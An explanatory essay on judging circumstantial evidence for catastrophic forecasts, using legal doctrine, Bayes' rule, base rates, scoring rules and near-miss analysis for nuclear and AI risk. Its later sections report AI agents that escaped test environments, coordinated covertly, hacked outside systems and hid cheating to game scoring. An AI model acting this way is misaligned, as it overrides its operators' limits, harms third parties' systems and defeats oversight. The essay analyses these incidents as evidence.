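# How to weigh circumstantial evidence for catastrophic forecasts

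## What counts as evidence for a catastrophe that has not happened?

A catastrophic forecast is a claim about the chance of a rare and very large harm within a stated time, such as a nuclear war before 2050 or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity this century. Scientists, governments and private forecasters make such claims about many hazards. Checking them is hard because the event has not happened and the records are short, so anyone deciding how far to believe them has to rely on indirect evidence. The theory of how to weigh that evidence comes partly from the courts, which have long had to reach verdicts on events that nobody saw, and partly from probability.

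Recent forecasts about AI show the difficulty. On September 9, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on keeping AI systems to human intentions) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) that this was his own estimate, not the company's, and he later said that the risk from today's models is low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Tim Harford discussed both men's figures in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, along with much lower ones from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Its forecasts for the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people were below 0.5%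 by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Extinction by 2036 would also count as a billion deaths by 2050, so it can't be the more probable of the two. But Hubinger's figure for extinction is more than double the project's 2050 figure for a billion deaths.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made experts' vague predictions testable by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting works poorly when the prediction is that everyone will die. If the event happens, nobody is left to score the forecast. If people are still alive in 2036, we learn little about the forecast, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% already thought survival was 90% likely.

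Today people have to argue from indirect material. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Eastern Eye recounted in *Why are companies unable to do anything* (2026). Someone who doubts the forecast can answer that AI has so far caused no disaster on anything like the scale in question. Both facts might be evidence about the forecast catastrophe, even though neither is an observation of it.

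### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Lawyers distinguish direct evidence, which comes from observing the event itself, from circumstantial evidence, which bears on a claim only through an inference. The Massachusetts courts' *Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* (2024) uses the example of a mail delivery. A person who reports seeing the mail carrier at the mailbox gives direct evidence that the carrier came. A person who reports only that there is mail in the box gives circumstantial evidence, because the listener has to infer the visit. Nobody can observe a catastrophe before it happens, so all the evidence about whether it will happen is circumstantial.

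American law mostly does not treat circumstantial evidence as weaker than direct evidence, although "merely circumstantial" means weak in ordinary speech. *Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* (2026), a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, tells jurors that the law gives neither kind more weight. In *Michalic v. Cleveland Tankers* (1960), Justice Brennan went further, writing for the Supreme Court that circumstantial evidence may be "more certain, satisfying and persuasive than direct evidence." The case concerned a seaman whose wrench slipped off a nut and struck his toe. No witness had testified that the jaws of the wrench were loose, but there was testimony that the tools were old and battered and that the wrench had slipped off every nut. Brennan held that a jury could reasonably infer the defect from that testimony. Justice Harlan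 dissented, finding no case at all because the man had already removed about fifteen of twenty nuts without mishap. Both judges accepted that a jury may rely on inference, but they disagreed about whether the evidence supported this one.

Richard Greenstein, in *Determining Facts* (2009), argues that direct evidence is a myth. His friend Alice walked into a room and hugged a man she saw from behind, thinking he was her husband, but he was her husband's brother. She would have said that she saw her husband, when she had only inferred it from seeing a man's back. Under the textbook definition, which Greenstein disputes, direct evidence reaches the fact in one reasoning step and settles it if the witness is fully credible, whereas circumstantial evidence stays inconclusive even then. We can keep that definition and still accept his useful point that a single step can be wrong. Data on false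 convictions support this point. According to Heller (2006), in *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence*, physical circumstantial evidence such as DNA and fingerprints is normally more reliable than eyewitness identifications and confessions, which are direct evidence, yet jurors routinely undervalue the physical evidence and overvalue the identifications and confessions.

The reluctance doesn't seem to come only from misjudging probabilities. Jurors tend to acquit in circumstantial cases even when they know that the probability of guilt is high enough to convict, and Heller proposes that this is because an innocent explanation is easier to imagine in such cases. *Seeing is Believing* (2014) reports four experiments in which people were less willing to impose liability on the basis of inference, even with controls for several of the usual explanations, including low subjective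 probabilities and the ease of ruling out rival stories. The same bias may plausibly affect how people respond to warnings about an unprecedented disaster, but this is a guess, because these were judgments about blame for past acts.

The standard for conviction is one part of the legal practice that should not be applied to forecasts. The Queensland Courts' *Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) allows jurors to convict on circumstantial evidence only if guilt is the only rational inference from it. A forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance claims far less than a prosecutor does, and accepts that survival is more likely. Showing that today's signs are compatible with a harmless future therefore does not refute the forecast. Compatibility with a disastrous future is also not enough to support it.

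### Chains and cables

The English judge Chief Baron Pollock gave the classic account of how weak pieces of evidence add up. In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), he told the jury that circumstantial evidence is like a rope of several cords, where one strand might be too weak to hold the weight but three together might be strong enough. He rejected the earlier comparison to a chain because a chain fails if one link breaks. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce recommended the same structure for philosophy, a cable whose fibres may be slender if they are "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected."

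*The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction* (David Hamer, 1997) repeats an Australian judge's arithmetic for combining uncertain facts. Suppose three independent facts are each 90% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs all three, its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which is lower than the probability of any one of the facts. Requiring a fourth such fact lowers it to about 66%. If any one of the three is enough, the conclusion fails only when all three are false, so its probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 99.9%.

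Arguments for catastrophe often depend on several steps all being true. Someone might reason that companies will build AI systems far more capable than people, that those systems will act against human interests, and that attempts to stop them will fail. If each step has a 46% probability given the steps before it, the probability of all three is just under 10%. A critic who lowers any one step to 5% lowers the total to about 1%. But to conclude that the disaster itself is that unlikely, the critic must also rule out other routes to it. The evidence for a single step can also consist of many separate observations, so discrediting one of them may not discredit the step.

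A case built on several pieces of circumstantial evidence can still fail, because the number of pieces doesn't show how strong each one is. In *Fennell* (2019), the High Court of Australia overturned a conviction that rested on a set of circumstances. By far the most significant was the testimony of two witnesses who linked the accused to a hammer, and the judges found that this testimony deserved so little weight that it was barely admissible.

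### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say how much a strand can bear takes a rule for changing a probability when evidence comes in. Bayes' rule does this, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Then:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × [P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false)]

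The likelihood ratio, in square brackets, is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is irrelevant.

Consider a claim with a prior probability (the probability before the evidence) of 1%, and an observation that is four times as likely if the claim is true, say 80% rather than 20%. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. The observation turns up for 80 of the true claims and 1,980 of the false ones, so the probability that a claim is true given the observation is 80/2,060, or about 3.9%. The evidence has nearly quadrupled the probability, but the claim is still very likely false. People who argue about a warning sign often misunderstand each other because one means that the sign raises the risk and the other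 means that the risk remains low.

Hamer makes the same point with a murder case. The accused and three other people stood to inherit from the victim. This is evidence of guilt, because a guilty heir would certainly have this motive and an innocent person usually would not. Taken alone, it still leaves the accused more likely innocent than guilty, with at most a one in four chance of guilt. If the accused had been the only heir, the likelihood ratio would have been larger, because an innocent person is less likely to be the only heir than to be one of four.

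An observation is evidence for a view only if it is more probable under that view than under its rival, however well it fits the view. The Ninth Circuit jury instruction gives the example of a sidewalk that is wet in the morning, which either rain or a garden hose could explain. If a neighbour leaves the hose running one dry night in twenty, the wet sidewalk is about twenty times more probable with rain than without. If the neighbour does it every second night, the same wet sidewalk is only about twice as probable with rain.

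The same comparison applies to the incidents at Anthropic. An alarmed reader has to estimate how probable such break-ins would be if AI were heading for disaster, and how probable they would be if AI were a manageable technology that companies sometimes test carelessly. According to Eastern Eye, Anthropic said that misconfigured environments had contributed and that it had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards. Those details make the incidents less surprising on the second view, which moves the ratio of the two probabilities closer to 1, though it would reach 1 only if the incidents were equally probable on both views.

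When there are several pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two pieces with a ratio of 4 each raise a 1% prior to about 14%, and three raise it to 39%, which illustrates Pollock's rope analogy. Hamer notes in a footnote that if the pieces depend on each other, the ratio for the second must be calculated taking the first into account. For example, two newspaper reports copied from the same press release count as little more than one piece of evidence.

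A forecast of 10% can be treated as an average over different pictures of the world, weighted by the forecaster's credence in each. Evidence changes the forecast by changing those credences. Suppose the chance of extinction within a decade is 30% on a grim picture and 1% on a mild one, and the forecaster gives the grim picture 31% credence. The overall forecast is 0.31 × 30% + 0.69 × 1%, or 10%. An observation four times as probable on the grim picture raises the credence in it to 64% and the forecast to about 20%. One that is four times as probable on the mild picture lowers the forecast to about 4%. The forecast will stay between 1% and 30% unless the forecaster changes the pictures themselves.

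### Base rates, calibration and scores

Bayes' rule requires a prior, which forecasters usually take from a base rate, or how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases. If 50 of a city's 1,000 insured drivers had an accident last year, the base rate is 5% a year. The set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable is the reference class, and the base rate depends on which class the forecaster chooses. If 12 of the 100 drivers under 25 had an accident, a young driver's risk is 5% when the class is all insured drivers and 12% when it is only those under 25.

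In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI is too unlike past events for base rates to be useful. Estimates of the risk of a car accident, they say, might vary by 20% or so with the choice of data, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify. They quote Tetlock's point that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, though he holds that base rates are still useful for events of that kind. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

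They also grant that this is a matter of degree, and that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one. A poor reference class leaves a wide range of defensible priors, and moderate evidence won't eliminate the disagreement. For example, if two people agree that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the one who starts with a prior of 0.1% ends at 0.4%, and the one who starts at 10% ends at 31%.

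For ordinary events, forecasters can find out afterwards how good their numbers were. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of 100 events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about 10 happen. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The two common ones work like this for a forecast of 10%:

| Scoring rule | Formula | If the event does not happen | If it happens |
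|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | (probability − outcome)², with the outcome 1 if the event happens and 0 if not | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) | natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, and the logarithmic score is minus infinity.

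### Five kinds of circumstantial evidence

We cannot use any of these scores to grade Hubinger's forecast today, so people arguing for or against such forecasts rely on other signs, mostly of five kinds.

- **Quiet years and precursors.** People point to the time that has passed without the catastrophe, or to precursors, which are smaller events or near misses produced by some of the same causes.
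- **Track records.** They look at the scored results of earlier forecasts by the same person or method, usually on more ordinary questions.
- **Early steps that came true.** Where a forecast describes a sequence of events leading to the disaster, they check whether the first ones have happened.
- **Agreement between methods.** They ask whether different ways of estimating the risk, or different groups of people, arrive at similar numbers.
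- **Conduct after error.** They watch what forecasters do when they turn out to be wrong, and how openly they treat the weak points in their own case.

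## What can a short record without a catastrophe show?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on August 9, 1945. By August 2026, that record was 81 years long. Some people take it as proof that deterrence works, and others attribute it to luck. To judge between them, we need to know how probable the same record would have been at different levels of risk.

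### From quiet years to a yearly risk

Suppose the chance of nuclear use is p in every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of a year without nuclear use is then 1 − p, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of 81 such years is 0.99⁸¹, or 44%, so a world with that much risk would have a record like ours nearly half the time.

The higher the annual risk, the less probable a record of 81 years without a catastrophe. Statisticians often set the upper bound at the risk that would have made the record only 5% probable. Solving (1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05 gives a p of 3.6% a year. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of years, which gives 3/81, or 3.7%. It works because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) for small p, and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

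| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one event in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | more than 99.9% |

The 81 quiet years nearly rule out a risk of 10% a year, but they barely distinguish between the lower values that people argue about. The chance of 81 years without a catastrophe is 92% if the annual risk is 0.1% and 44% if it is 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one 68%. A ratio of 20 would require about 330 years without a catastrophe. The difference matters because risk compounds. Over a century, 0.1% a year comes to about 10%, and 1% a year comes to 63%.

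Estimating p, rather than just putting an upper bound on it, requires a prior. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. With s events in n years, his formula gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the coming year, which is 1/83 here, or 1.2%. Harold Jeffreys, a British statistician, proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and 1, which gives (s + ½)/(n + 1), or 0.6%. Both priors are meant to be neutral, yet their answers differ by a factor of two. Counting 1945 itself as a year with an event also roughly doubles Laplace's estimate, to 2/84, or 2.4%. Before any data, both formulas give 50% for the first year, which is implausibly high for a nuclear war.

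It is also wrong to compound Laplace's 1.2% as if it were the known annual risk. Doing so gives a 70% chance of nuclear use in the next hundred years. Averaging over the values of p that the record leaves open gives 55%, because if the true risk is very low, it is low in all hundred years. On the same assumptions, the chance of another 82 quiet years is about even. More generally, a useful rule of thumb for anyone who knows nothing except the record is that a quiet period has about even odds of being followed by another one equally long.

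The record for AI is far shorter. Hubinger estimates the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance works out at about 1.05% a year if the risk is constant. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and at that rate we had a 96% chance of surviving them. Our survival was therefore only 1.04 times as likely if the risk is zero as it was if the risk is 10% a decade.

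### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers who build flight controls need to show that a failure rate is extremely low, and the obvious way to try is a failure-free test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the most quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They don't think this number is absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

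In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test such software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a test of one copy would take an expected 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. By the rule of three, a test without any failures would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low.

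They also examined a more promising method, in which engineers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

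Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and engineers remove them, leaving those that seldom show. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises this difficulty, even though it recommends statistical testing.

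A program may be perfect even if the test is too short to prove it. Engineers can add other evidence, such as the quality of the design, and Littlewood and Strigini agree that this lets them demonstrate higher reliability, though not nearly enough. The problem is worse for nuclear deterrence or advanced AI, because nobody can run 10,000 copies of the world.

### Risks that change

So far we have assumed that p is constant, which is unrealistic. If the yearly risks differ, the chance of a quiet record depends roughly on their sum, so the record limits the total risk over the period, not the risk in any one year. Suppose the chance of nuclear use was 20% in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.2% in each of the other 80 years. The chance of 81 quiet years is then 68%, so these risks fit the record better than a constant 1% does. They also imply that next year's risk is one-fifth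 as high.

A rising risk is the more worrying case. If a technology's yearly risk of catastrophe doubled from 1% to 2%, 4% and then 8%, the chance of four quiet years would still be 86%, but the risk in the fifth year would be 16% if the doubling continued. People who fear AI mostly fear systems more capable than today's, so they expect the risk to rise in roughly this way, although nobody has measured the rate of increase. We could learn more from the quiet years if we had reason to think that the coming years will resemble them.

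Software engineers urge the same caution. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that they know of no way to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Butler and Finelli add that a changing failure rate requires even more testing than a constant one, because testers must estimate the rate separately for each point in time.

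### Fat tails and the long peace

People also judge a danger by the average harm it has done so far. This can be very misleading when the distribution of harm has a fat tail, meaning that very large events are common enough to dominate the total. In a Pareto distribution, the standard example, the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the expected harm. If α is below 1, the larger ranges add more than the smaller ones, and the average has no finite value.

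Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, report a tail exponent (α) below 1 for deaths in pandemics, which implies an infinite average. Even with an α of 1.13, they say, it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution (the bell curve). In another of their examples, 85% of observations fall below the true average, so a typical record from such a process looks milder than the process is. A pandemic can't kill more people than there are, so the true average for pandemics is finite, but the largest event so far mostly determines the observed average, and the next one may be much larger.

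This criticism does not affect the calculation for nuclear weapons above. That calculation depends only on whether an event over some fixed size happened in each year, so (1 − p)ⁿ gives the probability of n years without one whatever the shape of the tail. Taleb and colleagues accept that yes-or-no forecasts behave better, but object that such forecasts leave out how bad the event will be. For threats that can spread and multiply, they ask for evidence of no harm rather than waiting for evidence of harm. This rule assigns the burden of proof and doesn't make the harm more probable.

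The best-known dispute about a quiet record and a fat tail is over the "long peace", the absence of war between great powers since shortly after 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), treated it as part of a long decline in violence. Cirillo and Taleb, in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), examined about two thousand years of wars, adjusting death tolls for world population. They found that the death tolls had a very fat tail, and they found no statistical support for a decline. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), used a shorter, better documented record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In his model, where the risk of war never changes, a peace like the present one is not unusual. The present peace would have to last another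 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

The two studies disagree about the data and how to measure a war, but both show that the record is too short to prove a decline. That doesn't mean there was none, since a test that needs another century of peace to detect an improvement would miss most real improvements. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Cunen, Hjort and Nygård looked for a break in data like Clauset's, using the whole distribution of battle deaths rather than only its tail. They found that wars probably became less deadly after about 1950. So the long peace gives Pinker's view weak support, and weaker still where the very largest wars are concerned, since they are the rarest.

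### Records that only survivors can read

A deadly enough catastrophe leaves nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases our estimates of risk downwards. In their simplest model, a catastrophe had probability P of happening in the past, and if it happened, observers like us still exist with probability Q. Among the histories that contain observers, the share with a catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 9%, so observers who treated their own past as a fair sample would greatly underestimate the danger.

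The argument weakens the evidence from the 81 years without a nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear war would leave only a 10% chance that anyone would be around to study the record. Given that somebody is around, the probability of 81 years without a nuclear war is 89% if the yearly risk is 1% and 99% if it is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio favoring the lower risk therefore falls from 2.1 to 1.1.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. One argument against it is that our existence is itself evidence about the risk. In the nuclear example, the chance that anyone is alive today is 93% at the lower yearly risk and 50% at the higher one, a ratio of 1.9. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.1 gives the original 2.1. The shadow appears only if we don't count our existence as evidence.

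Thomas seems to be right about the arithmetic, and anyone who rejects his conclusion has to explain why survival should not count as evidence. But philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Their disagreement may matter little for nuclear war, because most scenarios leave many survivors and Q is then close to 1. It matters more for events that would kill everyone. Even then, the dispute is about whether survival is even weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, and no answer to it would make quiet years a sign of danger.

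### Near misses

Since quiet years separate the plausible levels of risk so poorly, people look at the occasions when something nearly went wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A near miss like this divides the risk into two parts:

yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

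The number of near misses, however large, adds nothing by itself to what the years without a catastrophe already show about the risk. Suppose historians identify 20 near misses in the 81 years, all of which ended harmlessly. By the rule of three, the chance that a near miss escalates is at most about 3/20. Multiplying this by the rate of 20/81 near misses a year bounds the yearly chance of a catastrophe at about 3/81, the same bound we had without the near misses. If historians find 20 more that ended harmlessly, the rate doubles and the bound on escalation halves, so the yearly bound stays the same.

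A list of near misses adds evidence when we know from another source how strong the last barrier was. If Petrov's superiors would have launched on his word, and another officer might easily have believed the computer's missile warning, the incident came close to disaster and should raise our estimate of the risk. If several further checks stood between him and a launch, it should raise our estimate much less. Historians disagree about how close this incident came, and their disagreement matters more than the number of incidents on the list.

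The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal way of estimating the second part. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, reviews faults and mishaps at American reactors. For each one, analysts enter the actual equipment failures into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, leading to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's head, down to a thin inner lining. The commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

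This calculation works because the precursor and the accident involve the same plant, and because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates. It can still miss a route to disaster that the model leaves out, or a single cause that disables several systems at once. Nuclear crises also involve the same warning systems and chains of command that would operate in a real war, but nobody knows how often presidents or duty officers would fail.

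### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Another approach is to fit a curve to the sizes of many smaller events and extend it to the size of the catastrophe. This works best for asteroid impacts. Collisions between asteroids produce bodies of all sizes in fairly regular proportions, and gravity governs the paths of all of them. Astronomers can also check the large end of the curve by counting big asteroids with telescopes and counting craters on the Moon, where an impact would not have wiped out the observers. Small impacts are informative about large ones because both come from the same population of bodies and the curve has been checked at both ends.

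Even there, the risk to people depends on more than the frequency of impacts. We can estimate the chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will be on course for the Earth. But as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, we can't estimate the chance that humanity would deflect it.

We have plenty of data about small terrorist attacks but none about one that causes extinction. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a power law (a Pareto distribution), and extrapolates to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, though titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation crosses seven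 more. A very slight downward bend in the curve would lower the estimate a thousandfold or more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

The attacks in the data were mostly limited by what a group could do with guns and explosives in one place. An attack that threatened humanity would need something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered pathogen, so the line might equally bend upwards. A terrorist attack is evidence about the larger danger only if it involves something self-spreading. A failed attempt to grow and release a contagious pathogen could kill nobody and still be better evidence than a bombing that killed hundreds.

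### Forecasts of smaller and larger AI losses

The AI forecasting project that Harford discussed, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), tries to connect small and large losses directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading AI models forecast the chance of harm at several levels of severity, and the dashboard shows the median. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The models search the web, read sources and give a short rationale with each probability, according to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

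On September 10, 2026, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford's September 23 column gave less than 5% for 2050, perhaps because the dashboard updates weekly. The gap between AIRO and Hubinger is a little narrower if we use the institute's own figure. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

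These numbers imply an annual risk of about 0.14% between late 2027 and 2030, twice that on average between 2031 and 2050, and about 0.14% again after that. If AIRO is right, the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without the catastrophe is 99.5%, so a catastrophe-free record up to then would tell us almost nothing about the forecast. The lower thresholds give us more to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the institute's panel of human experts, who gave the catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050, also made a forecast for a smaller AI harm event.

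We might well learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, as Harford suggests, but only if the same process produces both, and the early signs for AI are not encouraging. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how to insure AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest possible loss from a single incident seems to be rising. Someone who watched only the number of incidents would conclude that AI was getting safer, even as the risk of extreme losses grew. The paper warns that if companies do little to control the extreme risks, rare and severe events could come to account for most of the expected loss.

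The data are also poor. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates incidents from a public database, cautions that the sample is biased because reporting is voluntary, and that the scale doesn't capture harm that builds up across many events. And titotal doubts that a curve fitted to deaths from AI would help, even if there were enough deaths to fit one. It would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, and the worry is about future systems.

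How a loss came about matters more than its size. A billion-dollar loss would have a lot in common with a loss of control over AI if it came from agents that acted against their operators' instructions and continued after the operators tried to stop them, but little if it came from chatbots' bad legal advice. AIRO forecasts misalignment incidents, cyber incidents and epidemics separately, so its results could eventually help distinguish losses by cause.

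### The AI agents that broke into other systems

The incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to near misses in the AI debate. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a Bloomberg article on insider.gr, OpenAI's researchers did not know about the break-in while the test was running, and hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) lists agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among those that breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year.

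Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, considers the Hugging Face break-in highly informative. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. He thinks the underlying cause is that current training produces models that seek high scores and will cheat and lie to get them.

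Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But they accept that the agents communicated covertly, violated instructions, hacked outside databases and hid their cheating. They also accept that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. The two sides therefore disagree less about what happened than about what it would take for the same behaviour to become a catastrophe.

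In reactor terms, some barriers failed during the break-ins. The agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them, they worked together, and the people in charge didn't notice in time. Any AI takeover would probably have to get past the same barriers, so the incidents should raise our estimate of the chance that those barriers fail. The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would try to disempower people, could keep running once governments and companies set out to shut them down, or could do physical harm on a huge scale. The final probability depends heavily on these later barriers, and nobody has anything like the regulator's failure rates for them.

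The number of incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Other companies reported similar cases soon after OpenAI's disclosure, and part of the increase may have come from people looking harder. The companies train their models in similar ways, so four companies with the same problem are not four independent observations.

Later events could help settle which explanation is right. If careless test environments were the main cause, break-ins should become rare once companies isolate their tests properly. If Christiano is right about training, more capable agents should keep finding ways around the new barriers, including in ordinary use.

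## Can scoring past forecasts reveal skill at rare catastrophes?

Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, but many forecasters have answered hundreds of ordinary questions, and those answers can be scored. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to trusting the catastrophic forecasts of whoever scores best, because even a very long record could not show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They support this objection with a thought experiment that anyone can check, and it forms part of their case against basing policy on such forecasts.

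### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F knows every true probability and states it. G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score.

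Their estimate assumes that F and G answer different questions, and this makes an enormous difference. The two forecasts differ only when the true probability p is below 1%. F's expected advantage on such a question, under the logarithmic score, is

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

This averages about 0.0025 as p runs from 0 to 1%. Only one question in a hundred is of this kind, so F's average advantage over all questions is 0.000025.

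Luck can easily outweigh an advantage that small. If F and G answer different questions, one of them may face more surprising outcomes. Each forecaster's score on a single question has a variance of about 0.25, so the difference between two such scores has a variance of 0.5, and the difference between their averages over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.5/N). For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the advantage must be 1.645 times this standard deviation. Solving for N gives 1.645² × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025², or about 2 billion. This is even more than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, because they work out in a footnote only how fast N grows as G's floor gets lower, leaving out the constants.

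If F and G answer the same questions, a surprise worsens both scores equally. Their scores are identical on 99 questions in 100, and the variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025. The number of questions needed, N, is then 1.645² × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025², or about 110,000. If all the questions have true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 are enough.

| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F is ahead | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
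|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| F and G answer the same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

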